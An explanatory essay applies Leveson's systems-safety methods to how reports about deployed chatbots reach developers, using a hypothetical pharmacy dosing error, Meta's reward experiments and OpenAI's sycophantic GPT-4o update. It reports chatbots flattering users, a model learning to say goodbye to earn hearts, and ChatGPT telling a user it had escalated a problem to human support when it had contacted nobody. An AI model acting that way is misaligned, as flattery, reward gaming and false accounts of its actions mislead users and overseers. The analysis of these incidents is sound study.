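# How reports from deployed language models reach developers, and whether failures of that feedback recur across incidents

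## What feedback does in a safety control structure

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and companies build products such as chatbots and AI agents on these models. After release, the organisation that trained the model (the developer) and the organisation that offers the product (the deployer, which may be a different company) see only a small part of what it does. They learn about harm mostly from ratings, complaints, automatic moderation flags, disclosures by researchers, press stories and lawsuits. A feedback channel is any route by which such information reaches someone who can change the system. How long a harmful behaviour continues after someone first encounters it depends largely on how well these channels work.

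Safety engineers encountered this problem in aircraft, chemical plants and water supplies long before chatbots existed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP, to explain it, and described the model in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. In older models, an accident is explained as a chain of failures, each causing the next. Leveson starts from accidents in which the parts work as designed and the damage comes from how they interact. STAMP treats an accident as the result of inadequate control of a whole system, so the investigator has to find out why the controls did not prevent it.

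A chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded in this way in 2014. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports that an automatic protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the plant's flare. The protection devices worked as their designers intended, but closing the outlet also trapped gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

### Acting correctly on a wrong picture

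A controller is any person, team or program that can act on the part of the system below it. Control actions go down from the controller and feedback comes up to it. A thermostat, for example, switches a heater on (the control action) and reads a temperature sensor (the feedback). Most systems have many such loops stacked on one another. An operator answers to a plant manager, who answers to head office, which answers to a regulator. The control structure is all of these people, organisations and software, together with the control actions and feedback that pass between them.

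A controller uses a process model and a control algorithm to turn feedback into action. The process model represents the state of the thing being controlled. A thermostat's process model is little more than the current temperature and the target, while a refinery manager's covers whether maintenance is up to date and whether staff follow the safety rules. The control algorithm is the set of rules for choosing an action based on that model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies Leveson's methods to AI, traces many routes to a loss to flaws in one or the other.

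A controller can follow its own rules and still do damage if its beliefs about the system are wrong. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a tank overflow that injured several workers. The control room operator had commanded the inlet valve to close, and the control board showed it as closed, but the valve was open. The board displayed only the command, and no sensor reported the valve's actual position. The flow meter read zero. An alarm that should have sounded at 7.5 feet was broken, and the operator did not know that. When a higher alarm did sound, the operator took it for one of the unit's roughly monthly false alarms and turned to an urgent problem elsewhere. Each step was reasonable for someone who believed that nothing was flowing into the tank, but the official report concluded that the evidence should have been clear enough.

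Leveson sorts unsafe control into four kinds: the controller gives a harmful command, fails to give a needed one, gives a sound one too early or too late, or stops one too soon or applies it too long. A wrong process model can produce any of these. She therefore takes a principle from systems theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". A position sensor on the valve would have helped at that tank, where better rules or more diligent operators would have done little.

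### How a CAST analysis proceeds

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is Leveson's method for investigating a past accident with STAMP. *Engineering a Safer World* lays it out in nine steps. Her later *CAST Handbook* groups the work into five, which Joel Parker Henderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, summarises:

1. Assemble the basic information: the system and its boundary, the loss, the hazardous state that led to it, the safety constraint that should have prevented that state, and the events, told without blame.
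2. Model the control structure that existed for this type of hazard.
3. Examine each component of the structure. Establish what it contributed to the loss, and why its behaviour seemed right at the time.
4. Look for flaws that run across the whole structure, such as poor communication, a weak safety information system, culture, economic pressure, or changes that nobody tracked.
5. Recommend changes, give someone responsibility for each, and set up feedback to show whether they worked.

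Questions about feedback come up in nearly every step of the analysis. For each decision, the analyst records what information the person had and what they needed but lacked. For the structure as a whole, the analyst compares the communication links that existed on paper with those that worked on the day of the accident. For example, before two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the air traffic centre at Karlsruhe saw the collision coming and tried to telephone the Zurich centre in charge. Zurich had more than enough channels on paper, but maintenance work had taken out the direct line and the backup telephone system also failed.

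A CAST analysis also covers why people did not use an existing reporting channel. Accident investigators often find that someone noticed the problem but did not report it, and then recommend more training. Leveson expects training to help little, because the reporting channel is usually at fault: the form is slow and awkward, earlier reports got no reply, or people fear punishment. One air traffic control project solved the first of these problems by letting staff report through an extra "cc:" on the email they were already writing to whoever could fix the issue.

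CAST can also be applied to software. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?* uses it to reanalyze an outage in which a service hung for almost two hours. The support team's letter to the customer blamed two incompatible settings and promised to forbid the combination. The CAST version adds that the company learned of the outage only when the customer called, although its on-call engineer should have had an alert within five minutes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls explanations like the letter's "root cause seduction", because fixing one cause gives an illusion of control while the process that produced it continues. Analysts have also started to apply CAST to AI. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies it to a hospital's risk-scoring algorithm.

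Hindsight is always a danger in such work, because once the outcome is known, the one warning that mattered stands out from the thousands that did not. Leveson uses safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between data that were available somewhere and data that a person could observe given the screen, the workload and the other alarms. A company that stores every chatbot conversation has almost all the data available, but its staff observe very little of it.

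### The control structure around a chatbot

Leveson depicts a typical regulated industry as two parallel hierarchies, one that develops the system and one that operates it, with information passing between them. For example, an aircraft maker tells airlines what its safety analysis assumed, and airlines tell the maker how the aircraft performs. Chatbots have the same structure, though the developer and deployer may be the same company. Companies divide the work differently, so only the general structure and rough orders of magnitude carry over from one company to another.

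Users are at the bottom of the control structure, along with third parties affected by their conversations, such as a child given a dose that a parent asked about or a person a chatbot falsely says committed a crime. Neither group can change the product, though users can complain or leave. Third parties often do not know that a conversation took place, and have no transcript to attach to a complaint.

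Support staff read users' messages. They can apologise, refund, close a ticket or forward it, but usually cannot change the chatbot. The trust and safety team, which handles abuse of the product and danger to its users or others, can suspend accounts and often runs the filters. The product team decides what the chatbot is for and how it should behave in the app. The model-training team chooses the examples and scores used to train the model. Executives can overrule any of these teams and withdraw the product, but they know it mainly through other people's summaries. Regulators and courts, which sit above the company, can order changes or impose penalties. They get their information from company filings, complaints and the press. A separate deployer has its own support desk, product team and management, but can normally change only what the developer allows.

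These people can make four main kinds of change, which differ greatly in speed. The quickest is to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A product team or deployer can rewrite it in minutes and release a tested version within hours or a day. The second is to a filter, a separate program that checks messages going in or out and blocks some of them. The trust and safety team can add a simple rule in hours, while retraining a filter that relies on machine learning takes days or weeks. The third is to the model version. Going back to an earlier version takes hours to a few days if the developer still has it running, and a deployer can do it only if the developer still offers it. A new version takes weeks or months. The slowest change is to the training signal, meaning the examples, ratings and scores that reward some behaviours over others.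 Only the model-training team can change it, and users notice nothing until the developer has trained, tested and released another model. An order from a regulator may take months or years, and the company then still has to make one of these four changes.

Quicker fixes are less thorough. A line in the system prompt can tell a model to avoid a subject, but the underlying tendency remains and can reappear under a different wording. Retraining goes deeper, but it can disturb behaviour that nobody meant to change. The support agent who reads the first complaint can make neither change, and the people who can retrain the model hear about the problem last and at third hand. Leveson notes that organisations commonly cope with time lags by delegating authority to people who get the information sooner.

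### From the first sign to a checked repair

A report must pass through seven stages to lead to a verified fix. First, someone must notice that something is wrong, which is hard when the wrong answer is fluent. At intake, the company receives and stores the report. At triage, it sorts reports by seriousness and sends each to a team. Escalation passes a report to someone with more authority to act. That person decides what to do, a team makes the change, and someone checks that it worked.

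A feedback path can collect reports well and still fail at the stages that follow. In the nine years before the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, the type of relief valve that stuck open there had stuck open eleven times at other plants. American nuclear operators had to report irregular events to their regulator, which built up an enormous store of reports, but nobody analysed them consistently until the accident.

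The last stage is the easiest to skip, because people feel the work is finished once they have made a change. Leveson wants the findings of each investigation to inform later audits, and any recurrence to prompt its own inquiry into why the first fix did not prevent it.

### Four failures of feedback, and inaction

Leveson's 2026 paper describes faulty feedback as incorrect, missing or delayed. Those three categories are enough for a sensor, but in a company, where a signal passes through people, queues and dashboards before anyone makes a decision, it helps to distinguish four failures.

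Feedback is missing when no channel carries the signal or nobody is looking for it. The tank valve without a position sensor is an example. Feedback is filtered when the organisation receives the signal, but a rule, threshold, summary or team stops it before it reaches anyone able to act. For example, engineers knew long before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 that the second O-ring in its booster joints was not a true backup. Nobody entered that fact in the relevant NASA centre's database, and the people who decided to launch did not know it.

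Delayed feedback reaches the right people too late to prevent harm it could have prevented earlier. Some delay is necessary for accuracy. A water utility can measure leftover chlorine quickly, but a laboratory test for bacteria provides more information and takes longer, so a careful utility uses both. Misread feedback arrives in time, but people misinterpret it or give it the wrong weight. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA's crews kept finding and fixing faults. The head of its human spaceflight programme took this as good news and reported that risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

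All four leave the decision-maker with a wrong process model, unlike knowing inaction, in which the right person has correct information and understands it but leaves things as they are because of cost, a deadline or a rival goal. Leveson's account of the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion describes both kinds of problem. The company discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward, which is filtering. The company also failed to intervene when its own audits identified serious risks. A better reporting form would not have fixed that, but changing who answers for the outcome, or what the company rewards, might have.

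Inaction and misreading can look identical from outside, because in both cases a person received a warning and no action followed. Telling them apart takes evidence of what the person believed at the time, such as a message, minutes or testimony. Some cases remain unclear even with that evidence, because a manager who would lose a bonus by believing a warning has a reason to find it unconvincing, and may doubt it sincerely.

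### A pharmacy chatbot gives the wrong dose

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on another company's model. The system prompt contains a dosing chart for a children's liquid painkiller, written when the chain sold only one strength, 20 milligrams per millilitre. The chain then starts stocking a bottle of 40 milligrams per millilitre, and nobody updates the chart. A child who needs 100 milligrams should get 5 millilitres from the old bottle or 2.5 from the new one. The chatbot answers "5 millilitres" in both cases, so a child with the new bottle gets 200 milligrams, twice the right dose. The model is following its instructions exactly, but its information about the stock is out of date. *Engineering a Safer World* calls this pattern asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes without matching changes in the parts that depend on it.

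The chatbot answers 800 dosing questions a day, including 40 from parents with the new bottle, who get wrong answers. Nine days pass before one of these parents happens to compare the answer with the label. She fills in the web form, and a support agent opens her report two days later. The agent tags it "inaccurate answer", which puts it in a queue with complaints about wrong opening hours. An analyst reads the queue once a week, so the report waits six days. The analyst sees at once that it concerns a dose but needs a day to find the pharmacist responsible. The pharmacist and the product manager take half a day to confirm the error and agree on a correction, and an engineer edits, tests and releases the new prompt in six hours. Five days later, a reviewer discovers that the Spanish version has its own prompt, which still contains the old chart and accounts for 4 of the 40 wrong answers a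 day.

| Stage | Days | Wrong answers per day | Wrong answers during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 9 | 40 | 360 |
| Intake | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Triage | 6 | 40 | 240 |
| Escalation | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Decision | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Change | 0.25 | 40 | 10 |
| Checking | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 23.75 | | 770 |

The delay in noticing the problem leads to the most wrong answers, 360, followed by triage with 240. Making the edit twice as fast would spare 5 families, while reading the complaint queue every day would spare 200 by cutting the wait from six days to one. Not every parent follows the advice, but if only one in ten does, every figure shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same. A rise in use partway through would change the order. For example, if a flu outbreak doubled the number of questions halfway through, each later day of delay would lead to twice as many wrong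 answers.

The reported repair time also depends on when the company starts counting. If it counted from escalation, the company could truthfully report a repair in under two days in its postmortem, the written account of the incident. That would leave out the 680 wrong answers given before escalation.

Two changes would help more than faster engineering. The chain could have a pharmacist read 30 randomly chosen dosing answers every day. One answer in 20 is wrong, so the pharmacist would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of reading at least one wrong answer in a day, and about a 95% chance over two days. Noticing the error in two days instead of nine would prevent 280 wrong answers. The pharmacist can recognize the error only if they know about the new bottle and the conversation shows which bottle the parent has.

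The other change is to let the support agent switch off dosing answers when opening the complaint on day 11. That prevents the 310 wrong answers that would otherwise be given before the new prompt is released. It also withholds 760 correct answers a day for nearly eight days, about 5,900 in total, and agents will sometimes switch off answers over a complaint that turns out to be mistaken. The choice looks easy for a painkiller, because users can read the printed leaflet or phone a pharmacist, but it is harder when they have nowhere else to ask.

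## Ratings, usage figures and A/B tests

A chatbot user can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, choose the better of two replies shown side by side, or come back the next day. Companies record and count all three actions to find out how well the product is doing, and some also use them to train the next version of the model.

### How clicks and visits become figures

Product managers watch running figures on a dashboard. The satisfaction rate is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, the win rate is the share of side-by-side choices that a version wins, and the return rate is the share of users who come back within a day or a week. To find out whether a new version would improve these figures, a company runs an A/B test. It gives the new version to a random group of users, leaves another group on the old one, and compares the two groups' figures.

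*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes A/B tests at Meta, whose AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each group typically gets 10% of the traffic, and the comparison covers one week. Meta calculates "breadth", the average share of days on which people used the characters, and "depth", the average amount of use among those who used them at all. If people with the old version chat on an average of 2 days out of 7, and those with the new version on 2.1, breadth has risen by 5%.

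Ratings are much scarcer than visits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. In an A/B test with a million prompts per group, the existing version would get about 1,000 hearts. A version that got 1,097 counted as a 9.7% improvement, but the margin of error ran from about 7 to 187 extra hearts, so the true gain could have been anywhere from under 1% to nearly 19%.

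Meta picked hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already meant to stay may be more likely to click.

Averages also hide rare harm. Suppose the new version in an A/B test handles a million conversations, and in one of every 5,000 it encourages someone to stop taking a medicine they need. That makes 200 dangerous conversations. If users rate 1% of conversations, the company can expect two ratings from those 200, and both may be thumbs-up because the chatbot agreed with what the person already wanted to do.

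### How the same clicks become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a program gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. People cannot rate every reply written during training, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings they would have given. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples from real conversations, each marked as having received a heart or not. They raised the share with hearts to 10% because the natural rate would have left very few in the training data.

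Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula to model side-by-side choices. Each reply gets a score, and the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to prefer either reply. If 55% of people prefer a flattering reply to a plain one, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher.

Training can turn that slight preference into a strong habit. Han and colleagues had the model write four candidate replies to each prompt and trained it on the best-scoring one. If half of a model's candidates flattered the user and the candidates did not otherwise differ, the best-scoring reply would be flattering unless all four were plain, which would happen one time in 16. A 55% preference among users would then make 94% of the training examples flattering. Real replies differ in many other ways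 that affect the score, so one round has a weaker effect than this, but developers run thousands of steps.

### One signal in both roles

Han and colleagues describe two uses for their reward model. It scores a new version before release to forecast how users will react, and it supplies the reward in training. Its forecasts looked excellent. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests, but Meta had trained none of those versions directly to earn hearts.

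The team then trained three versions that differed only in the weight of hearts in the reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation, sometimes in every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their safety scores fell too. The reward model also tended to mark down proper refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

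A manager who saw only the count of hearts would have released the worst of the three. A dashboard that displays the quantity training aims to raise has the same defect as the control board at the overflowing tank, which showed the command sent to the valve but not the valve's position. Meta's team caught the problem because it had a separate score for helpfulness and because people read the replies. Han and colleagues therefore advise against approving releases on the heart score without other checks.

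A separate measurement also exposed a bad version of Meta's AI characters. When Nie and colleagues tested their twelfth version on prompts from users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It also used its models of thumbs-up clicks and continued chats only to select training examples, and left open whether to use them as a direct reward.

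The A/B test could expose that version because people used it less. It offers no such protection against a fault that people enjoy.

### Whether users reward flattery

A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Several experiments suggest that people rate such replies well. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher than that of other replies and trusted the model more, both in imagined situations they read about and in live chats. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.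 The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and a click on "better" would not have recorded these reasons.

Usage figures may not distinguish objective chatbots from sycophantic ones. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) felt less respected by an objective chatbot than by sycophantic ones, but they exchanged about as many messages with it (3.57 per discussion, compared with 3.28 for the most sycophantic version).

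User preferences vary, however. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses what users wrote about ChatGPT, classifies about 10% of the discussions as positive towards sycophancy. In about 1%, people said they no longer knew which answers to believe. One of them had quit a job over a project that the chatbot had praised, and this kind of regret comes long after a user would normally click thumbs-down.

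### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a company rewarding a fault that its users liked. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It traces the company's interest in usage figures to early 2023, when OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure of success.

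*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, its default model, on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. OpenAI called this method "local user preference optimization". *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reposts a fuller text of the same Wall Street Journal article, reports that early versions trained this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick one. That success encouraged engineers to keep using the method, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. The LM Arena results were weak evidence against that warning, because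 visitors to the site make the same kind of choice that the model had trained on.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the ratings contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that an OpenAI model designer also blamed the system prompt that accompanied the launch.

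Before launch, OpenAI engineers narrowed many candidates to a handful and tried them on some users. Users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back daily. Its automated test results generally looked good too, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The company's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

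OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, which it called a "vibe check". Some of them said that HH felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because the figures showed that users who had tried it liked it.

The postmortem gives the sequence that followed:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts releasing the update.
- Friday 25 April: the release is complete, and the company begins two days of monitoring.
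- Sunday 27 April: it concludes that the model is not behaving as intended and changes the system prompt late that night.
- Monday 28 April: it starts returning users to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

Users had complained about the flattery almost at once. Some of the replies they posted were ridiculous and others were dangerous. Georgetown Law cites one in which ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

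### Missing, delayed or misread

The dates suggest that delay was not the main failure. OpenAI's testers raised their concern before 24 April, and the people deciding on the launch considered it and went ahead. The company could have held the update back without the weekend's complaints. Delay did add to the harm, because about three days passed between the start of the release and the new prompt, and the product had 500 million weekly users. But once the complaints came in, OpenAI acted fairly quickly.

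OpenAI misread the feedback it had. Testers warned it in time, but it gave their judgement less weight than the ratings, and took the ratings as evidence that the update was good for people when they showed only that people liked it. Some feedback was also missing. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no launch test to detect it, and it acknowledges that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. The missing test made the misreading easier, because the testers had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. OpenAI's own conclusion is similar. It says it should have interpreted the feedback correctly, and it has promised to let concerns like the testers' block a launch even when the figures look good.

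The decision-makers may instead have understood the problem and launched anyway. The two main accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that, according to three employees, it opened a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy by name. If the people who approved the launch had read that channel and believed it, the failure was knowing inaction, not misreading. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had approved the update and what the company had known beforehand. Misreading is more likely on the published evidence, but internal messages could change that conclusion.

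### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to a version from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored model as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. On the morning of 29 April, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) already attributed the flattery to a series of updates.

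GG was therefore in use for about four weeks before HH replaced it. Ratings and return visits over those weeks had not led OpenAI to withdraw it, while Altman had been receiving emails about strangely intense conversations since March. If GG was sycophantic too, the quick repair in April removed the worst of the problem but left an older part of it in place. OpenAI kept GG because earlier versions were worse at mathematics, science and coding. Altman had publicly acknowledged the fault by then, so keeping GG looks more like knowing inaction than the original launch does.

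The same figures also made the fix look like a failure. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing.

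Some users who objected to GPT-5 had good reasons. A warmer tone is not always sycophancy, and a company that ignored every complaint about coldness would discard useful information. But a fall in ratings doesn't show whether a new version has become less useful or has stopped flattering users.

### What a rating form can collect

A more detailed form could record some of the reasons behind a rating. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the online marketplace eBay, examined how companies ask for feedback. The researchers inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features, and the team studied the forms in the other 32, which included ChatGPT, Google Gemini and six eBay features. They then asked 24 eBay specialists in fields such as design, engineering, law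 and privacy to evaluate three products each against 11 criteria. They also designed a form and watched 13 eBay users try to use it to report an imagined problem.

Many of the existing forms were hard to find. Some appeared only when the user hovered over a reply or pressed and held it, and others were inside a menu. Some products accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone. In the user tests, everyone noticed thumb icons placed directly below the AI's output, but some people missed thumb icons laid over an image.

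People reporting an answer that was merely unhelpful clicked thumbs-down without difficulty. Several of those reporting a harmful answer or a technical fault saw the thumbs buttons but passed over them at first, because they thought the buttons were for voting. They searched the menus instead for a way to report a problem or contact support. A dashboard based on thumbs ratings may therefore undercount the cases that matter most, though the sample is too small to say by how much.

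Those who did click often disagreed about what they were rating. Even with a single reply on the screen, some thought the question was about that reply and others about the whole feature. In the lists of reasons that followed, evaluators found options such as "being lazy" and "overactive refusal" unclear, and had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". In eBay's trial form, people took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and did not think of harassment. Existing forms always listed quality problems but only sometimes listed harm, bias or offensive content, so users might not realise that the company wanted to hear about those too.

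Frik and colleagues conclude that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons alone produce "a large but shallow pool of feedback". They still recommend starting with the buttons, because users found five-star ratings and text links worse. After the click, they recommend offering six to eight plainly worded reasons, letting people choose several, and adding a comment box. All of this should be optional, since some people would otherwise leave without voting. They also recommend that companies keep the options for harm and bias even if people rarely choose them, and tell people on the form who will see their feedback and what the company will do with it. Most existing forms did not give people this information.

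This evidence tells us more about how people understand a form than about what happens afterwards. The 13 users were responding to invented scenarios, and all the evaluators worked for eBay. eBay also funded the research and employs two of the authors, although the outside researchers ran the user tests. Nobody measured whether the new form led product teams to fix more problems. The form would also have done little about GPT-4o's flattery among users who enjoyed it, because they had no complaint to explain.

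For people who do recognise a serious problem, Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option alongside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and, where possible, a direct link to customer support. Several participants wanted that link so they could get an answer.

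## Written complaints and bug reports

Unlike a rating, a written complaint can explain what happened, what the user was trying to do and why it mattered. Far fewer people write complaints than give ratings, so what happens to each message matters a lot.

### From the user's message to an engineer

A message sent through a support form or help chat goes to a support agent, often after a chatbot has tried to answer it. The agent categorizes the message, replies, and opens a ticket in the engineers' system if the problem looks like a fault in the product. Programming tools often let the user type "/feedback" and a comment, which goes directly to the product team, usually with technical details of the session. A forum post reaches an engineer only if a moderator or support agent passes it on, or if an engineer happens to see it.

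The engineer then tries to reproduce the fault. In most software, repeating the same steps produces the same fault, but a language model chooses its words partly at random. A prompt that failed for the user may therefore work for the engineer, and a single bad answer may be a chance result. For this reason, the engineer wants the conversation itself, the time, the model version and the settings, and preferably several similar reports.

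Many complaints never reach developers. The user may find no way to send one, the person who receives it may not know which team is responsible, or staff may be unable to tell a real fault from the routine complaints that any popular product gets.

### How often people notice first

Companies seem to depend on human reports more for generative AI than for other online services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with the same number from its other cloud services. The generative AI services include Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automatic monitors, which check for signs such as errors and slow replies, detected the rest. Microsoft's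 engineers as well as its customers reported incidents, so customer complaints account for only part of the 38.3%.

The researchers give two main explanations. Almost half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and Microsoft's teams had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. A monitor that counts errors does not detect a nonsensical reply that arrives on time, so users often had to report such replies. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents they detected, compared with 74 in other services.

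Reports from people took more work to handle. Microsoft had to transfer 14.3% of human-reported generative AI incidents between teams, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected. A monitor's ticket identifies the failed service and often links to a troubleshooting guide, while a customer knows only that the answer was wrong. Generative AI incidents also took about 70% longer to resolve on average than other incidents. Human reporting can explain only part of that gap, because generative AI incidents that monitors detected also took longer.

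But only 6.6% of the generative AI incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those that monitors reported. Someone had already judged these complaints serious enough to record as incidents, so the figure does not show what share of all complaints are justified. The records also do not show how many justified complaints support agents closed before anyone opened a ticket.

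### People who could not reach the company

In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about advice that ChatGPT was giving her son. She had not complained to OpenAI because she could not find a phone number for the company. Hers is one of 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received in about a year. Gizmodo obtained them through a public records request for *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. The thumbs and report buttons described earlier appear inside the product, where a user's relative may never see them.

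In another case that April, a paying user in Pennsylvania had asked ChatGPT to compile and save some writing. ChatGPT replied several times that it had passed a problem to human support and was contacting them every hour. According to the complaint, it later replied that it had contacted nobody. The user had believed that the report got through, and a user who believes this has no reason to look for another way to complain.

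*Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, by the news site FedScoop, covers about 200 complaints about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including several about absent customer service. A subscriber to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, wrote that the company had not answered repeated attempts to contact support. In a complaint that FedScoop (2025) published, a customer in Taiwan blamed ChatGPT's instructions for wiping several storage drives and said OpenAI had provided no human support.

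Neither outlet could verify the complaints, and some are hard to believe. One person who said that OpenAI had blocked or ignored messages to its bug-report channels also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to pay them a $500,000 salary. Support staff also have to sort through messages like this, and some may describe a real fault. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common the problem is, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time and few people think of writing to a federal agency.

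The FTC is also a poor substitute for a support desk because it does not answer each complaint. It stores complaints in a database for law enforcement and uses them to choose what to investigate and to warn consumers about trends. A spokesperson did not tell FedScoop whether the agency was using these complaints to investigate any AI company. A person in Virginia who had not slept for more than 24 hours, frightened by ChatGPT's stories, used the FTC form to ask for contact from a human at OpenAI and escalation to its trust and safety leadership.

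### Complaints that stop with the first reader

An early warning about Microsoft's Bing chatbot reached an official company channel but went no further. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft Answers titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes Microsoft Answers as the company's official community and feedback site. Sydney, as Microsoft spelled it, was the code name of a chat feature that the company had been testing in India since late 2020.

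Gupta reported that the chatbot had become rude and, when threatened with a report, had replied that nobody would listen. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes more of the exchange. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) found that another user on the forum asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

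Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited number of users in February 2023, and within days they were posting similar conversations. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had drawn "literally zero" complaints of this kind during a year in several markets. Matsakis reports that he later conceded his team seemed to have overlooked some. If Parakhin believed his tweet, complaints made on the forum had not reached him, and he took their absence as evidence that nothing was wrong. A representative who did not recognise the product could not know which team should see the complaint.

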